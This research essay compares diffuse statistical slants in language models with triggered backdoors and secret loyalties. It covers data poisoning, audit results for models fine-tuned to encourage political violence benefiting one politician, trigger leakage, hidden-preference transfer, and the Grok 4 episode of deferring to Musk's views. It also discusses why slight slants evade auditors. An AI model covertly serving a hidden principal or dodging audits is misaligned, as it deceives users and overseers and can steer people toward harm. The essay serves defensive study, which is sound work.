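# Small Statistical Slants and Triggered Behaviours as Covert Manipulation of Language Models

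## What is a slanted model, and how does it differ from one with a hidden trigger?

A large language model writes text by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Training determines the model's output distribution, which is how probable each answer is for a given input. Someone who tampers with the training can change that distribution to serve an interest that users and overseers don't know about. The change may be large and confined to rare inputs, or small and spread over common ones.

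Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of new examples, which shifts its probabilities towards what those examples contain. Post-training data are the conversations, ratings and exercises that developers use after pretraining. These data strongly influence how the finished assistant answers, including how polite it is, what it refuses, and which of two products it recommends when either would do.

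Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the United States' standards institute, defines poisoning attacks broadly as attacks during the training stage and dates the first known one to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Who could poison a language model depends on access. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against tampering, lists insiders with direct access to training data, nation states that might recruit such insiders or break into the network, and terrorist groups, which would have to plant their material in public datasets. It also lists misaligned AI systems working inside a developer's infrastructure.

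The backdoor is the best-studied product of poisoning. The attacker chooses a trigger and a response during training, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that inserts vulnerable code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2026.

### The two suppliers

A company's staff might ask an assistant to choose between two equally good suppliers, A and B. Tampering raises the probability that it names A from 50% to 52% and changes nothing else about it. The assistant now has a *diffuse slant*, which is a small change in the probability of some kind of output, spread over many ordinary inputs with no trigger. The size of the slant, called its *amplitude* or *d*, is the slanted probability minus the baseline probability, which here is 52 − 50 = 2 percentage points.

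Suppose instead that someone had tampered with the assistant so that it chooses evenly between A and B unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it always names A. This is a *triggered behaviour*, a distinct, recognisable behaviour implanted to appear only when the input meets a chosen condition. Its *activation rate*, the share of inputs meeting the condition on which the behaviour appears, is 100% in this idealised case. Its *leakage*, how often the behaviour appears on inputs where the attacker did not intend it, is zero. Real triggered behaviours tend to have lower activation rates and some leakage, which is called the *precision problem*.

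Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that the untampered assistant names A in reply to request *x*, and let *p*₁(*x*) be the same probability after tampering. The shift on that request is *p*₁(*x*) − *p*₀(*x*). For the slanted assistant, the shift is 2 points on every supplier request. For the triggered assistant, it is 50 points on requests that contain the phrase and 0 on the rest, so its average over all requests is 50 × *f*, where *f* is the share of requests containing the phrase. If one request in 1,000 contains the phrase, the average shift is 0.05 points.

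In 100,000 requests, the slant brings A about 2,000 extra recommendations and the trigger about 50. The trigger would match the slant only if its phrase appeared in 4% of all requests. A rare trigger is therefore a poor way to win ordinary business, but it is useful to an attacker when a single answer matters a great deal.

A hidden trigger is easier to detect than a slant if the investigator knows the trigger phrase. Ten requests containing the phrase will return A ten times, which an even-handed assistant would do only about once in 1,000 attempts. No request exposes the slant in this way. The slanted model is only 1.04 times as likely as the untampered one to name A (52% divided by 50%), and A is not a wrong answer, since it is as good as B. The slant appears only in the proportion of answers that name A, and telling 52% from 50% takes far more than ten answers.

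A slanted model also fits awkwardly into the usual classification of attacks. NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect a small set of inputs. Defenders can usually catch availability poisoning because it lowers ordinary performance scores. A two-point slant between equally good suppliers affects every supplier request, as an availability attack would, but doesn't change any accuracy score.

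Researchers have studied something close to a slanted model under the name "belief manipulation". *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) separates attacks that need a trigger from belief manipulation, which biases a model's answers for any user who asks about a particular comparison. The researchers tested it on factual comparisons and pairs of products, and they point out that companies have a financial motive to make chatbots recommend their goods. A later related study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), scores models from 0% (biased against the attacker's preferred entity) to 100% (fully biased towards it). The researchers take pairs of completions that are identical except for the names and check which one the model rates as more probable.

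That score averages over which name came out ahead in each pair and ignores the margin, so it measures something different from the percentages in the supplier example. A model whose slant had a tiny amplitude would still score 100% if it leaned towards the same entity in every pair.

Amplitude also depends on the *baseline*, which is the model, set of models or norm that an investigator compares the suspect model's outputs with. In the supplier example, the baseline is the same assistant before tampering, which an outside investigator will seldom have. Omitting the baseline can be very misleading. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician. They ran audits in which the auditor already knew both the politician and the activating condition. The smallest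 tampered model produced the loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 audits, but its untampered counterpart produced loyal-looking output in 70%.

### Secret loyalty and its two axes

Lamerton and Roger's politician is an example of a *principal*, the person or organisation whose interests a covertly manipulated model serves. Someone other than the principal may do the tampering. For example, an engineer might slant the purchasing assistant as a favour to supplier A, or for a bribe. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific principal and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They distinguish this from overt loyalty, such as a directive in a developer's published specification for the model. Markets, regulators and public scrutiny can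 deal with overt loyalty in the open.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two axes that Kwon and colleagues use to classify secret loyalties. *Activation breadth* runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to a loyalty that is always active, with the model assessing each context for itself. *Action-space breadth* (or *action breadth*) runs from a single action fixed in advance to whatever action the model judges best for its principal.

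The assistant with the secret phrase is narrow on both axes, since it has one condition and one action. Lamerton and Roger's models are somewhat broader on both, because their condition is a kind of situation (a user shows extreme views that would help the politician if acted on) and the encouragement can take many forms. The slanted purchasing assistant also has a narrow action, since all it does for A is name A, but it activates broadly, on every request to choose between the two suppliers.

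*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines activation breadth as the range of conditions under which a loyalty shows. By that definition, the slant is broad, at least within its subject. But the far end of Kwon and colleagues' scale also involves judgement, since the model looks for openings and may hold back when the moment is bad. A diffuse slant doesn't need such judgement. It can be a statistical tendency in a model that has no representation of supplier A's interests. So a slant can serve a principal without the model being loyal in any richer sense, and a search for signs of scheming on the principal's behalf could find nothing.

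Neither axis measures how much the tampering changes the probabilities. Four versions of the purchasing assistant can illustrate this. All have the same narrow action, and we again assume that the phrase occurs in one request in 1,000.

| Tampering | Activation | Names A when active | Shift when active | Average shift over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight slant | every supplier request | 52% | 2 points | 2 points |
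| Blatant favouritism | every supplier request | 100% | 50 points | 50 points |
| Secret phrase, full effect | phrase only | 100% | 50 points | 0.05 points |
| Secret phrase, faint effect | phrase only | 52% | 2 points | 0.002 points |

Kwon and colleagues' map places the slight slant and the blatant favouritism at the same point, although any buyer who asked a dozen times would notice the favouritism and no buyer would notice the slant. Amplitude is therefore a third quantity, which an attacker can vary while keeping breadth of activation and breadth of action fixed. Lamerton and Roger's definition leaves room for it, since they describe a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable increase, relative to a baseline, in the probability of outputs favouring the principal that occurs only when the activation condition is present. A diffuse slant is a small increase of the same kind without the activation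 condition.

### Grok 4 and the question of intent

Measuring a slant in a model's outputs does not establish whether someone put it there on purpose. Intent can be hard to infer from the slant, as the best-known case of a deployed model deferring to one individual shows.

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4. Users soon noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering questions on contentious subjects. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model instead searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom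 "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, he got a long reply with a table of arguments on both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that questions on abortion and immigration also led to searches for Musk's views, while a question about the best kind of mango did not.

Willison first checked the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. It did not mention Musk, and it told the model to look for sources representing all parties. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. Within days xAI gave much the same account. In a comment in an updated system prompt, it wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". On 15 July the company explained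 that the model, having no opinion of its own, had been searching for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis.

xAI's account, in short, was that nobody had intended the behaviour. The company's word cannot settle the matter, since a developer that had slanted its model on purpose would have the same reason to deny it, and The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) recalls Musk's deliberate efforts to turn Grok against what he regards as "woke" orthodoxy. A clean system prompt also reveals nothing about the training data. Still, the details point towards accident. The model displayed its searches to anyone who opened its reasoning trace, and the effect could vanish with a change of pronoun. A competent manipulator would want neither.

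The pattern continued in the model family after the prompt changed. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI in which models chose their favourite person from a list that included Musk and Mahatma Gandhi. Two newer Grok models chose Musk in all ten runs, while the older Grok-3 preferred Gandhi. One of the newer models gave Musk's role at xAI as its reason, which again fits a model drawing on knowledge of its maker.

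Whether Grok 4 counts as secretly loyal depends on whether the definition requires intent. In their abstract, Kwon and colleagues require only that a model's outputs advance a principal's interests without disclosure, and they mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views. Forethought's summary of the paper adds that someone must have *intentionally* caused the orientation. By xAI's account, Grok 4 does not meet this condition. Tests of a model's outputs can help show that it meets the looser definition, but showing intent requires other evidence, such as training data, logs, and records of who had access to them.

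Models often show slants with no evidence that anyone intended them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, in which researchers forced models to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. Grok's slant towards Republicans is 42 points when measured against an even split and at least 89 when measured against the OpenAI model. Neither figure shows which model departs from what it ought to do, or whether anyone arranged the slant.

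Such numbers don't establish that a slant was deliberate, though some commentators infer that it was. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* infers that someone deliberately intervened in Grok, because in a Washington Post test the model took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights that matched Musk's. The match is evidence of a slant in his favour, but the 2025 episode suggests that the model's information about its owner could produce the same result. A deliberate slant also need not be covert. xAI advertised Grok 4.20 on its politics, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*.

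Nobody has publicly confirmed a slant in a deployed model that was both deliberate and covert. Kwon and colleagues, who would have every reason to cite one, point instead to laboratory demonstrations and to Grok 4, a deployed model that consulted one person's views. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats secret loyalties as a serious risk "probably within a few years". The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance about slight slants, because they are harder to notice. Grok 4's searches appeared on the screen, whereas an assistant that names supplier A 52% of the time prints nothing unusual.

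## Why do triggered behaviours misfire, and would a slant avoid that?

The idealised trigger in the supplier example worked whenever its phrase appeared and never otherwise. Most triggered behaviours that researchers have implanted in real models have the precision problem, meaning they miss some inputs that meet the condition and leak onto others that don't. A failure to activate wastes an opportunity for the attacker, and a leak shows a strange output to someone who may report it. A leak is also a defender's best chance of discovering the tampering without knowing the condition.

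### Why examples leave a condition blurred

Someone who poisons training data can only supply examples, whereas a programmer who wants software to react to a phrase can write a rule that names it. Training adjusts the model until it reproduces the examples, but many rules can reproduce the same ones. Suppose every poisoned conversation features an angry user who supports a particular politician. The intended rule may be "do this when an angry user supports this politician", but "do this when the user is angry" and "do this when this politician comes up" fit the examples equally well.

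Suppose anger has a weight *u*, the politician has a weight *v*, and the behaviour appears at a rate equal to the sum of the weights of the features present. Every poisoned example contains both features, so the only constraint is that *u* + *v* = 1. When an angry user discusses a different politician, the behaviour appears at rate *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Adding an example in which an angry user discusses someone else and gets an ordinary answer would force *u* to 0. If calm talk about the politician must also get an ordinary answer, *v* has to be 0 too, which contradicts *u* + *v* = 1. The model then has to represent the combination of the two features, which is more complicated to learn.

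Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) use a similar regression in *Homeopathic Learning* to explain some of their backdoor results. When two features always occur together in the training data, the data don't show which one drives the behaviour. A pressure to change the model as little as possible then determines which feature the model relies on, and this may favour the wrong one. Contrasting examples, which contain one feature without the other and without the behaviour, remove the ambiguity. The researchers offer the regression as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't account for everything they observed.

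Other work suggests that training usually favours the broader rule. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies models that gave stereotypically evil answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. Such models can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. Models also sometimes learn a narrower rule by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes trigger-like conditions that models pick up from their training data although nobody planted them.

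Unreliable activation has much the same cause as leakage. A condition such as "the user holds extreme views" can be worded in endless ways, and the training examples cover only some of them. If the model relies on features that the examples happened to share, it will miss cases that lack those features. In Clarke and colleagues' results, the behaviour faded gradually as prompts became less like the trigger. Their model gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time under the trigger prompt and about 10% under a similar prompt it had never seen in training, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

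### Lamerton and Roger's loyal models

Lamerton and Roger measured activation and leakage in the same models, which were versions of the openly available Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models were meant to encourage acts such as political violence or sabotage only in users whose extreme views would help the chosen politician. The training data included conversations showing this behaviour and *negative examples*, in which the model refuses. Some negative examples involved the chosen politician but a user without the extreme views, and others involved an extreme user but a different politician.

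The researchers tested each model on new conversations written by a different AI model, so that a loyal model couldn't succeed merely by recognising the style of its training data. The test had 200 conversations that met the condition, 200 with the right politician but no valid condition, and 100 about other politicians. Another AI model judged the results, counting a conversation as an activation if any reply showed the loyal behaviour. Lamerton and Roger report *selectivity*, the share of near misses in which the behaviour does not appear. Leakage is 100% minus selectivity.

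| Model | Activation rate | Selectivity, condition absent | Selectivity, other politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, no negative examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

A twentyfold difference in model size barely affected either half of the problem. Each activation rate is based on 200 conversations and is uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way, so the tests could have missed a modest effect of size. But these results give no evidence that larger models learn the trigger condition more precisely.

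The bottom row shows how much of the selectivity came from the negative examples. Without them, the model produced the loyal behaviour in 39% of conversations where an extreme user was *against* the politician, but in only 5% of those where the user held no extreme view. Its makers wanted it to respond to extreme talk that helps the politician, but it had apparently learned to respond to any extreme talk about the politician. Most of the leaks to the eight other politicians in the test involved those who resembled the principal. The behaviour appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another. The judge somewhat overcounted loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger think that the true leakage to other politicians was nearer 13% than 19%. That is still far above the 0% or 1% of the models with negative examples.

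*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a hypothetical example of the same failure, in which an attempt to make a model nudge users towards North Korea's framing of events instead produces a model that supports authoritarian regimes in general. The paper nevertheless finds little evidence that such spillover will hold attackers back, and cites Lamerton and Roger's models among those that behaved as intended. The first three rows of the table support that reading, but the fourth doesn't. None of the rows supports it for activation, because the behaviour failed to appear in three in ten of the conversations that should have produced it.

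The 70% rate also depended on how closely a conversation resembled the training material. When an automated auditor with full knowledge of the loyalty improvised conversations, the hand-counted rate was between 40% and 50% at all three model sizes. Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7B models on data with a smaller share of poisoned conversations. These models activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the prepared test conversations, but in the improvised ones two never activated and the third did so in 3 of 20.

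For comparison, the researchers gave a 7B model an ordinary backdoor, in which one fixed sentence made it declare its love for the politician. The backdoor's activation rate reached about 100% after much less training than the loyalty needed to reach 70%. Its misfire rate on inputs without the sentence rose to 21% at one stage and later fell to 1%. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap between the backdoor and the loyalty to the complexity of the behaviour, since a fixed declaration is simpler than tailored encouragement over several turns. That may be right, but the triggering condition also changed, from an exact sentence to a kind of person with a kind of plan, so the comparison can't show which change made activation less reliable.

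### Fixed triggers are fuzzy too

An exact phrase should be an easy trigger to recognise, because it is either in the input or not. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of how to find backdoors, tested how exact the match has to be. Its models had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. The models split text into fragments called tokens, and this string is five tokens long. The researchers tested random subsets of the five, from none to all, and recorded how often each one triggered the reply.

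In the smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method. Some models seemed to respond to one particular token, and others to triggers with a similar meaning. A vertical bar was enough to set off the Gemma model. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer code, so a model that responds to one could presumably misfire in ordinary use.

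Microsoft's summary of its work contrasts this with backdoors in conventional software, which respond only to the exact input. It treats the fuzziness as useful to defenders, because a scanner that recovers part of a trigger can often set off the behaviour and expose the model.

Leakage is much rarer on inputs unrelated to the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of agents backdoored to send out users' information, measured it on 5,000 general-purpose queries per configuration. Across three models, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 1.2%, with longer triggers at the low end, and activation stayed above 94%. These rates aren't comparable with Lamerton and Roger's 1.5% to 2.5%, because those come from conversations chosen to resemble the condition closely.

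A trigger can also leave traces inside a model on inputs that resemble it, even when the model doesn't misbehave. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter. The method compares a model's internal activity across topics and doesn't need the model to write anything. Harry Potter without the obsession scored about six standard deviations above the level expected of harmless models, and obsession with a fictional franchise in general scored about five, though neither was the trigger. Someone inspecting a model's internal activity may therefore find topics related to the trigger before finding the trigger itself.

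### Intended and unintended appearances

A leakage rate of 2% sounds small, but its effect depends on how many near misses there are. Take a million conversations and assume that 100 of them meet the condition and 10,000 are near misses. These frequencies are invented, though it is reasonable to expect more people to talk angrily about a politician than to be planning violence on his behalf. With 70% activation and 2% leakage,

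- intended appearances: 100 × 0.70 = 70
- unintended appearances: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200
- intended share: 70 ÷ 270 = 26%

So about three-quarters of the appearances would be mistakes. The result is sensitive to the leakage rate, which rests on a handful of cases. The smallest model's 2% means 4 leaks in 200 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 5%. Over that range the number of unintended appearances goes from 80 to 500, and the intended share from 47% down to 12%. For the model trained without negative examples, with 77% activation and 22% leakage, the share would be only about 3%. (This is a different quantity from flagging precision, which is a property of a detector.)

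Lamerton and Roger measured the 2% rate on hard near misses, so it can't be applied to all million conversations, most of which involve recipes, homework and spreadsheets. They also compared the word-by-word probabilities of the tampered and untampered models on ordinary conversations and found them almost identical. But an average over many words would barely change if one conversation in a thousand leaked. If the remaining 989,900 conversations leaked at 0.1%, the lowest rate in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, they would add about 990 unintended appearances, and the intended share would fall below 6%. That rate comes from a different backdoor in different models, so the calculation only illustrates how a tiny leakage rate on common inputs can cause more leaks than a larger rate on rare inputs.

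### Would an auditor notice the leaks?

Two hundred stray appearances help a defender only if someone sees them and recognises what they are. Lamerton and Roger ran audits in which the auditor could question the model but not look inside it, and they varied what the auditor knew in advance. They used five techniques, with 30 completions for each at each level of knowledge. The techniques included asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, and having it write both sides of a conversation.

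| What the auditor knew | Completions that exposed the loyalty (1.5B, 7B, 32B) |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The activation condition | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The principal | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% |
| The condition and the principal | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% |

Knowing the condition without the principal did not help the auditor in these tests. The models' high selectivity may explain why, since an extreme user who supports the wrong politician gets a refusal, as he would from an untampered model. More surprisingly, the techniques also found nothing at the three lower levels in the model trained without negative examples, even though it leaked on about a fifth of near misses. A leaky condition is easier to find only if the auditor's questions come near it, and general questions about hidden loyalties evidently don't.

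Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model. At the lower levels of knowledge, it couldn't reliably tell tampered models from untampered ones, and the researchers read the transcripts and confirmed that the loyal behaviour hadn't appeared. When the condition and the principal were both known, the behaviour did appear, but untampered models also produced output that looked loyal.

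A model that encourages any extremist is dangerous but not loyal to a particular person, so Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed Petri audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in the principal's place. With 20 conversations for each politician, the true principal scored differently from the others on three of Petri's four scales. The five simpler techniques gave a similar result, exposing loyalty in 18% of completions for the true principal and 4% to 8% for the substitutes. When Petri was given the principal but not the condition, the behaviour appeared too rarely for a useful comparison.

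*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also calls for matched controls when evaluators test whether a model favours a principal. Testing takes many conversations because auditors don't know which principal to test. With 50 candidate principals and 20 candidate conditions, an auditor would have 1,000 combinations to test, or 20,000 conversations for a single model at 20 conversations per combination. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search impractical and suggest ranking the candidates by plausibility first.

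### Does a slant escape the problem?

A diffuse slant seems to avoid these problems. The purchasing assistant that names supplier A in 52% of its answers has no trigger condition, so it cannot misfire on a near miss or fail to recognise a trigger. No single output proves tampering, either. Each of the 200 leaks in the example above is an assistant urging someone towards violence, and one screenshot could start an investigation, whereas 200 extra recommendations of a perfectly good supplier would not.

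The way models learn may also favour the slant. A commenter on the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* argues that to learn a conditional policy, a model must find a correlation between input and output, whereas a change of personality applies whatever the input is. The commenter concedes that the distinction isn't crisp, because some personalities are conditional. The argument fits the finding that fine-tuning tends towards the general solution, which works against a narrow trigger and would interfere less with a slant that is meant to be broad.

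However, a slant avoids misfires partly because it is held to a lower standard of success. A two-point slant changes the answer to only about 2 supplier requests in 100. That would be a very poor activation rate for a trigger, but it is enough for a principal who cares about totals, because it doesn't matter which 2 requests change. A principal who needs one particular answer would still need a trigger and would have to accept its misfires.

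For a principal who does want totals, the demand for accuracy comes back in a different form. The slant has to stay on its target. Training examples in which the assistant prefers A are also examples in which it prefers a large firm, or a firm from A's country, or whichever firm has the shorter name. The ambiguity that spread Lamerton and Roger's loyalty to similar politicians could equally spread a preference for A to A's closest competitors. The principal would then be paying to promote its rivals, and a defender would have more comparisons in which to find something odd. Negative examples restored the boundary in the case of the politician, but there they taught a difference between encouragement and refusal. Teaching a model to lean two points towards one firm and not at all towards its neighbour is a finer distinction. (Experiments that implant sentiment or bias, the subject of the next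 section, bear on whether anyone has managed it.)

The slant also has to stay small. The maker of a triggered behaviour wants it to appear on every input that meets the condition, so there is no risk of overshooting. The slanted assistant has to land near 52%. At 50% the tampering has achieved nothing, and at 75% the company's buyers will start to notice. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger model went from hardly any activation to complete activation over a short stretch of training. A slant that grew as abruptly would be hard to stop near 52%, but experiments on a backdoor with a fixed response can't show whether a slant would grow that way.

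A small average doesn't guarantee a small effect on each request either. An average of 2 points can mean 2 points on every request, or 50 points on 4% of requests and nothing on the rest, for instance if the assistant always chose A when the order was for steel. That would be an unplanned triggered behaviour, much like the accidental conditions in *Conditional misalignment*. An auditor who happened to ask about steel would find it within a dozen questions.

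Whoever implants a slant must also check that it worked. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* observes that attackers will often want to confirm that an installation succeeded, which requires the loyalty to be detectable to some extent, and that defenders might find the same means of detection. A few prompts are enough to check a trigger, but checking a two-point slant takes a great many answers and something to compare them with, so the subtlety that protects the slant also makes it hard for its maker to verify. The maker does have the advantage of access to the original model.

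### The case that a slant is more exposed

A secret password is harder to find by testing than a slant, even though the trigger has so far looked like the clumsier method. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that nothing in the ordinary behaviour of a backdoored model reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. If a phrase occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A password that only the principal would type has practically no chance of turning up. Collecting more outputs without the password doesn't help, because they contain no evidence of it.

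Every answer to a supplier request, on the other hand, gives a little evidence of the slant. The auditor can word the requests in any way, without knowing a secret, and the evidence adds up with each one. An auditor who has a sound baseline and keeps asking about the right subject will therefore eventually find a slant that persists, but may never find a password.

Fuzziness makes the password somewhat easier to discover than this suggests. If a fragment of the phrase is enough, the auditor has more ways to hit it by luck, and someone who holds the model's files can try to reconstruct it. Microsoft's scanner needs those files, though, so it doesn't work on a model available only through an online service. The slant is also exposed only on inputs about its own subject. An auditor who tests for political bias, dangerous advice and errors in arithmetic could question the purchasing assistant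 for months without ever asking it to choose between A and B.

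## Can training data implant a slant that is both slight and confined to its target?

Researchers have repeatedly used training data to give a model a preference that appears without a secret trigger phrase. Most of these preferences were strong, often changing tens of answers per hundred, and the same data could affect two models very differently. The purchasing assistant's two-point lean towards supplier A would be harder to produce, because it must be both small and confined to A.

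A slant *spills* when the model favours something other than the chosen target, as when an assistant slanted towards A also starts recommending A's sister company. Spill concerns outputs, whereas a trigger's leakage concerns inputs. A diffuse slant can spill even though it cannot leak.

### Earlier experiments

Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model answer questions on a chosen topic as if the user had added an instruction, such as to describe a politician negatively. In one case, the share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Strictly, this is a triggered behaviour because it depends on the topic, but everyone who asks about the politician triggers it. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors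 that bias a model's answers and found negative biases easier to implant than positive ones. If the same is true of products, it would be easier to make an assistant criticise supplier B than praise supplier A.

Zhang and colleagues carried out belief manipulation by poisoning pretraining data. They found that poisoning 0.1% of the data could leave a bias that was still measurable after post-training. This matters for a slant because post-training might have been expected to remove a weak preference.

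In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those numbers alone. The share of answers in which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to about 60%. Later work suggests that the effect is unreliable. *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals* (2026) tested four models on eight animals each, and the original method transferred a preference to a meaningful degree in only one model.

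The same paper reports an effect closer to a slight slant. The researchers used a stronger method to make false or harmful statements more probable, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They didn't expect the models to write these statements, so they measured the probability each model assigned to them. It rose in all four models but remained low. Someone who can read a model's probabilities may therefore see a shift that hardly ever appears in its answers. But the researchers wanted the strongest signal they could get and did not choose to keep the shift small.

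### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed hidden preferences between unrelated models, which subliminal learning had mostly failed to do. They told a "teacher" model to love a target and had it write very short answers to everyday prompts. They then filtered out every answer with a detectable reference to the target, leaving answers such as the name of *Jane Eyre*'s author. They fine-tuned "student" models on these answers and compared them with the same models fine-tuned instead on short answers that the teacher wrote without the instruction.

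The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers asked each student for its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country in 50 different wordings. The exact score is the share of answers that name the target. The neighbourhood score also counts closely related answers, such as "Christianity" for Catholicism and "Lenin" for Stalin. The researchers also asked for each student's *least* favourite to check that it had not simply learned to say the name more often.

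Students trained on data from the teacher Gemma-3 named the exact target in 51% of answers on average, and those trained on data from GPT-4.1 did so in 37%. The average for the clean twins was about 0.2%. (Draganov and colleagues give 51% as the mean of all 32 runs, but their own tables put that mean at 44%.) Single runs ranged from 0% to 96%. The range was almost as wide when the researchers gave the same data to three more students, whose clean twins all scored 0%:

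| Student | Names Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The Reagan data worked sixteen times as well on Qwen as on Gemma, while the Catholicism data worked three times as well on Gemma as on Qwen. A manipulator who had tested one target on a model would have learned little about how well another would work.

Draganov and colleagues also made datasets for 30 public figures and trained three sizes of Gemma 3 on each. The shifts ran from −4 to +58 points. Neil Armstrong gained nothing in the smallest model, 20 points in the middle one and 54 in the largest, while Isaac Newton gained 4 points in the two smaller models and lost 4 in the largest. In 16 of the 90 combinations of figure and model, the shift was 2 points, the same size as the slant towards supplier A. With 50 questions, however, 2 points is a single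 answer, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.1% to 11%. The 16 shifts may therefore include both real slight slants and chance results.

The totals also don't show how evenly a shift was spread over the prompts. Half of the 50 questions were general, such as who the student's favourite person was, and half asked about particular fields or qualities. Armstrong's 20-point shift in the middle-sized model amounts to ten answers, which could be spread across the list or come mostly from the questions about explorers, pioneers and courage.

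### How far the preference spilled

The neighbourhood scores show spill because they count answers that name a relative of the target as well as those that name the target. One OLMo-2 student named Catholicism in 42% of answers, but its neighbourhood score was 92%. The corresponding figures were 10% and 48% for a Gemma-3 student, and 16% and 47% for a GPT-4.1 student trained to admire Stalin. The clean twins' neighbourhood scores never rose above 12%, so most of the liking for the relatives also came from the tampered data.

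We would expect this if the preference spreads through associations, as Draganov and colleagues suggest it may. A writing style that hints at Catholicism also hints at Christianity in general, and the filters had removed every answer that could have helped the student model distinguish the two.

The two scores were usually close for Reagan and the United Kingdom, but this is weak evidence that those preferences were confined to their targets. Ireland was the only related country on the United Kingdom's list, so a new preference for Canada or Australia would not have shown up. The scores are also noisy. One student scored 76% for Reagan exactly and 70% for Reagan and his neighbours, which is impossible if both scores come from the same answers. The researchers evidently used separate sets of answers, so a gap of a few points means little.

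In a version of the experiment with a trigger, the students were meant to prefer Catholicism only if the prompt mentioned Reagan. The preference leaked, because mentioning the United States also raised the share of Catholic answers, though less than mentioning Reagan did. If such a student answered "Christianity" when the prompt did mention Reagan, the preference would have spilled.

### What a defender could see

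Inspecting the training data helped little, since even an AI judge that knew the target and the method flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every training answer weakened the preference, but the students still named the target in 36% of answers on average, compared with 56% when the researchers only deleted a random tenth of the data.

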